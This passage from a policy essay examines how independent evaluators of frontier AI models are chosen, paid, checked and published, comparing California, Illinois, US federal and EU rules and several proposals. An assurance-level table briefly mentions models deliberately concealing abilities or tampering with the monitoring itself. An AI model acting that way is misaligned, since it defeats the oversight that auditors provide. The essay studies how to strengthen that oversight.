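Evaluators can also use a second test to estimate how many flaws both teams missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 6 serious flaws in a model and another team, working independently, finds 8, with 4 flaws on both lists. The first team found 4 of the second team's 8, so its detection rate is about 50%. If its 6 flaws are half of the total, the model has about 12. The teams found 10 between them, so about 2 are still unknown. In general, if the teams find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> flaws and *k* are on both lists, the estimated total is *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *k*.

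The estimate is too optimistic if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, since both teams will tend to report the same easy ones. It also assumes that the teams don't share findings and that they agree on what counts as a serious flaw. The disagreements in King County suggest that teams may not agree on this, even when the rules are written down.

Repeat tests are less efficient when serious flaws are rare. In Gujarat, 44% of readings under the old system were over the limit, so five repeat tests had about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. An auditor who always reported compliance would soon be caught. If only 10% of AI models have a serious flaw, five repeat tests have about a 41% chance of including a flawed model, and the second team might still miss the flaw.

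Planting flaws avoids this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman, who proposed that an employer test its monitors by secretly changing something and seeing whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies anyway. For AI, a public body could ask a developer to weaken a safeguard in a test copy of a model and send the copy to an evaluator as if it were an ordinary assignment. As with the models in *AuditBench*, the results wouldn't give a reliable overall detection rate, but an evaluator that misses several easy planted flaws probably isn't looking very hard.

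Later events can provide a third check. A funder could hold back part of an evaluator's fee for a year, then compare the evaluator's report with the flaws other people had found in the same version. This would reward evaluators for finding flaws that matter outside the laboratory. It would be slow, and it would work poorly for the most serious risks, because society wants to prevent the disasters that would show what an evaluator missed.

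### Five questions about any arrangement

An evaluator's incentives depend on the answers to five questions. The evidence for the suggested answers comes mostly from outside AI.

- **Who selects the evaluator?** Someone other than the developer should. Where there are too few specialists for a lottery, a public body could appoint one for a fixed term. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an AI evaluator would.
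- **Who pays?** Developers can contribute to a common pool, which pays the evaluator the same whether or not it finds a problem. The fee has to cover a thorough search.
- **Who checks accuracy?** A separate team should retest a random sample without warning and choose its own methods. Both misses and false alarms should cost the evaluator something.
- **Who may publish?** The evaluator should be able to publish its findings without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. Publication matters most when no authority will act. Pollution fell in Gujarat although the auditors reported only to the plants and the regulator, while public ratings in King County seem to have made inspectors more lenient.
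- **Who must respond?** The developer should have to answer each serious finding by a deadline, and an authority should be able to restrict the model if the answer is inadequate. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were the ones that could lose their electricity.

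## Do current AI laws and standards contain these safeguards?

California, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that deal with outside evaluation of AI, and a bill in the US Congress would go further than either state's law. None of the four schemes has good answers to all five questions, and in most cases the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator. California's law and the federal bill both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government designates or licenses to check AI systems.

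| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | US FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Law, but voluntary for developers | Law, with compulsory audits from 2028 | Bill | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary |
| Who selects the evaluator? | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs if it is very large | Developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts |
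| Who pays? | Developer, but not by result | Developer, but not by result | Developer, but not by result for the yearly audit | Normally the developer |
| Who checks accuracy? | The state can withdraw a designation | Nobody in particular | The government can revoke a licence after a miss | The Commission can test a model itself |
| Who may publish? | No rule about findings | Developer, with redactions | Developer, with redactions, for the yearly audit | Developer reports to the AI Office and publishes some summaries |
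| Who must respond? | Nobody | Developer need not adopt the auditor's advice | Developer, and the government can restrict a dangerous model | Developer, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Illinois and California

California and New York already had frontier AI laws, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs, and the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people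 who worked on it.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. That mostly means confirming that the developer has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an autonomous cyberattack that does over $1 billion of damage, and has followed it. A developer could pass by following a weak framework, and the auditor might never test a model. This is very close to the system-checking that Power described. Still, an auditor who reads the files carefully may find something serious, for example that staff skipped a safety review to meet a launch date.

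The developer publishes the report within 30 days. The developer can first remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it explains the redactions. State officials also receive the redacted version, so they may learn little more than the public does. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the audit rules don't oblige the developer to make them, though the attorney general could act on a reported breach.

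Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. The state must also have a procedure for withdrawing a designation, and the grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. Missing a serious flaw could count as such conduct, but the law doesn't require anyone to check for missed flaws. IVOs will report each year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

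The law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, has promoted it in stronger terms, crediting it in a statement from his office with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations" to help keep AI safe. The law establishes evaluators, but developers decide whether to use them. Although the same statement calls the framework voluntary, someone who read only the quotation could easily think that California now requires outside testing, in which case the law itself would be providing symbolic assurance.

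Legislators removed a provision that could have made this worse. Under an early draft described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. A certificate would have helped developers in court even if the search for risks behind it was weak, so they would have had a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Connecticut has gone a little further in a pilot programme with up to five IVOs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

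### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this additional requirement would cover roughly five companies.

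The IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest IVOs could disagree widely about that. The IVO could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff, and it would have to report any limits on its access. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't see an unfavourable report first and withhold it from the government.

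The licensing rules resemble the vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model. An IVO loses its licence if a developer it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that missed a weakness would therefore lose its future income from this work.

Whether the threat is large enough depends on how many misses come to light. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 10% of models have a serious flaw, and that a superficial assessment finds 20% of flaws and a careful one 60%. Careful work then prevents a miss 4% of the time. If half of all misses come to light, it reduces an IVO's yearly chance of losing its licence by 2 percentage points. If it also costs $1 million a year more than superficial work, it pays for itself only when the licence is worth more than $50 million.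 The deepest audits might cost several million dollars a year, according to a very uncertain estimate by Brundage and colleagues, so many licences could be worth less than $50 million.

An IVO could also protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of in every report, because the bill's grounds for revoking a licence don't include false alarms. The developer would push back and could hire a different IVO, but it might object just as strongly to real weaknesses.

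The bill is strongest on what happens after a serious finding. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes strict timelines for developers after each assessment. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This would give evaluators' findings far more weight than they have had so far in the United States, at least for the most extreme risks.

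The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit and reporting duties for catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's law among those the bill targets. The yearly federal audit would largely replace the one in Illinois, but if federal officials later wrote weak rules for IVOs, no state could set stricter ones.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Companies can choose to sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if a model is no riskier than one already shown to be acceptable, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code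 also calls for evaluators to have appropriate access, but doesn't define what that means in practice.

A developer that wanted a mild report could therefore choose its evaluator carefully and offer narrow access while still following the wording of the code. The main protection against this is the European Commission's power to have the model retested. If the new test finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce it or take the model off the market. Officials can use this power when they suspect an evaluation was weak, but no rule requires the Commission to retest a random sample of models, which could catch weak evaluations that nobody suspects.

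The safeguard most often missing is a check on the accuracy of evaluations. Neither state law provides for repeating a sample of them, the official summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention it, and in Europe it is optional. Independent selection of evaluators is almost as rare. The American schemes do better on payment, since all three have some rule against fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again.

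### AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are meant to show how thoroughly an auditor was able to investigate, which even a reader who trusts the auditor needs to know.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly using the model from outside | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
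| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some access to the model's workings | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years, with full access and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

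The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. After three weeks of outside access, a level 1 auditor might report finding no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests and check whether staff follow the written policy, so it could catch a developer that had published only its best results.

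Labels like these would reduce symbolic assurance, because a reader could see that a level 1 report was not meant to rule out concealment. But they describe an auditor's time, access and methods, and don't show how well it detects problems. Two teams with the same level 2 access could have detection rates of 20% and 60%. Brundage and colleagues propose to address this with an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB that could take away an auditor's accreditation. If this body judged auditors mainly by their files, as the PCAOB's inspectors do, both the files and the audits would probably improve.

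The proposed independence rules also become stricter at higher levels. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the developer has to pay the auditor, but the developer can pay at levels 1 and 2, the two that are realistic now.

### A common fund for evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would take selection and payment away from developers altogether. They compare the present arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Many AI evaluators are also small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. The proposed system would work as follows:

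1. AI companies pay compulsory fees into a fund.
2. IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan for the evaluation.
3. A fund administrator chooses among the qualified bidders. The company can object to an IVO's conflicts of interest or lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, without seeing the findings.
5. A separate oversight body decides who can be an IVO and reviews a selection of finished evaluations, some of them chosen at random.

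The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter statement of the overall result and its limits. If the IVO found a serious problem, the company would have to fix it or explain its objection, and the IVO would then test any fix. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

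Of the laws and proposals considered here, this one comes closest to meeting the five criteria. It even includes ways to check accuracy. Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto, and certifying bodies could slip simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work as a test.

But the repeat evaluations would follow warning signs instead of random selection, so they could miss an evaluator whose weak work raises none. Payment would also depend on following the approved evaluation plan. IVOs could change the plan if they documented and justified the change, but one that noticed something odd in the last week would find it easier to finish the planned tests than to write a justification. Kalkar and colleagues oppose paying IVOs more for finding more failures, which avoids the exaggeration that bounties encourage. Accurate IVOs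 would instead get more work later, a weaker and slower reward than the bonus in Gujarat. Most of the bodies in the proposal don't exist yet, and legislators would have to make companies pay.

### The evaluators' own standard

METR and the other members of the AI Evaluator Forum have set their own conditions for independent evaluation, called AEF-1, without waiting for legislation. For example, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. AEF-1 comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. The standard is voluntary, so developers don't have to comply with it.

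After Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum in November 2026, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he makes several specific objections to AEF-1.

The AEF-1 checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation team is simultaneously employed by the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a job or have an offer of one. Bak-Coleman points to a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, while the form correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. He notes that the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. This is his strongest objection and the easiest to fix, because the forum could add a question about recent and prospective jobs. His evidence for the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures, which went further than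 the checklist required.

An evaluator's wish for future access is harder to address through disclosure. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he wants the developer to invite him back, and argues that no item on the checklist would catch this. METR's footnote about its work at OpenAI shows that the concern is real. But almost every evaluator wants to be invited back, so readers would learn nothing from a disclosure that they couldn't have guessed. Evaluators would be under less pressure to please developers if they had a right of access that didn't depend on the developer's goodwill, or if someone other than the developer assigned the work, as under the pooled fund.

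Bak-Coleman also objects that the evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Publishing those stakes would let readers judge for themselves. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop one developer from controlling an organisation that evaluates its rival. Bak-Coleman mentions Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Goodfire would have to disclose the investment if Anthropic still held it, and Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls the company.

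AEF-1 lists minimum conditions, so evaluators who meet them may do more. But an evaluator can cite a completed checklist when critics question its independence, and the checklist is weak evidence of independence if it leaves out the most likely conflicts of interest.

### The developers' case for flexibility

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, prefers that companies arrange their own assessments and bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". An outsider might check the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A model far from any dangerous threshold might need only a quick check, while one close to a threshold would get a fuller one.

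There is a good argument for targeting tests in this way. Few people can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge whether the result would help a terrorist, and testing harmless models on a fixed schedule would waste their time. Evidence from pollution inspections in Gujarat also supports targeting.

In Gujarat, though, the regulator chose the targets. Under the forum's approach, the developer decides when outsiders come, who they are and what they see, and it has the most to lose if they find something. Its staff know best where the problems might be, but they can also most easily steer an evaluator away from them. As a compromise, evaluators could decide how deeply to look, with advice from the developer. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by letting the IVO report more often than every six months if it thinks the risks justify it.

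### What stricter rules would cost

Each additional person with access to a developer's secrets could leak them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act let developers stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes. Repeat evaluations increase the risk of leaks because a second team needs much the same access as the first. If the first team couldn't keep notes, the second will also struggle to work out why their results differ.

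Strict evaluations also take time. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading developers. A level 2 audit takes at least several months, so the company may have replaced the model before the auditors finish. An IVO that reported every six months would write about one report for every three releases. None of the four legal schemes makes developers wait for an evaluator's approval. If one did, evaluators would face the kind of deadline that seems to have hurt the FDA's drug reviews.

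Skilled evaluators are scarce, so strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude people who are hard to replace. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and that the two groups often think about AI risk in similar ways. A law that barred everyone who had worked for a leading developer in the past four years would exclude some of the people most likely to find a flaw. Requiring people to disclose past jobs would lose much less expertise than excluding them, and an evaluation organisation could exclude only staff who own shares in the company or are negotiating for a job there.

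Legislators could also write standards into law too early. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier AI evaluation still lacks agreed technical standards. If a regulator prescribed a list of tests now, developers would learn to pass them, and evaluators could cite the list as a defence long after the tests had stopped revealing anything. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete. But the bill itself defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the rules would not cover those models until Congress changed the law.

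A law can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring repeat evaluations, in which a second team looks for what the first missed, without specifying how either team should test.
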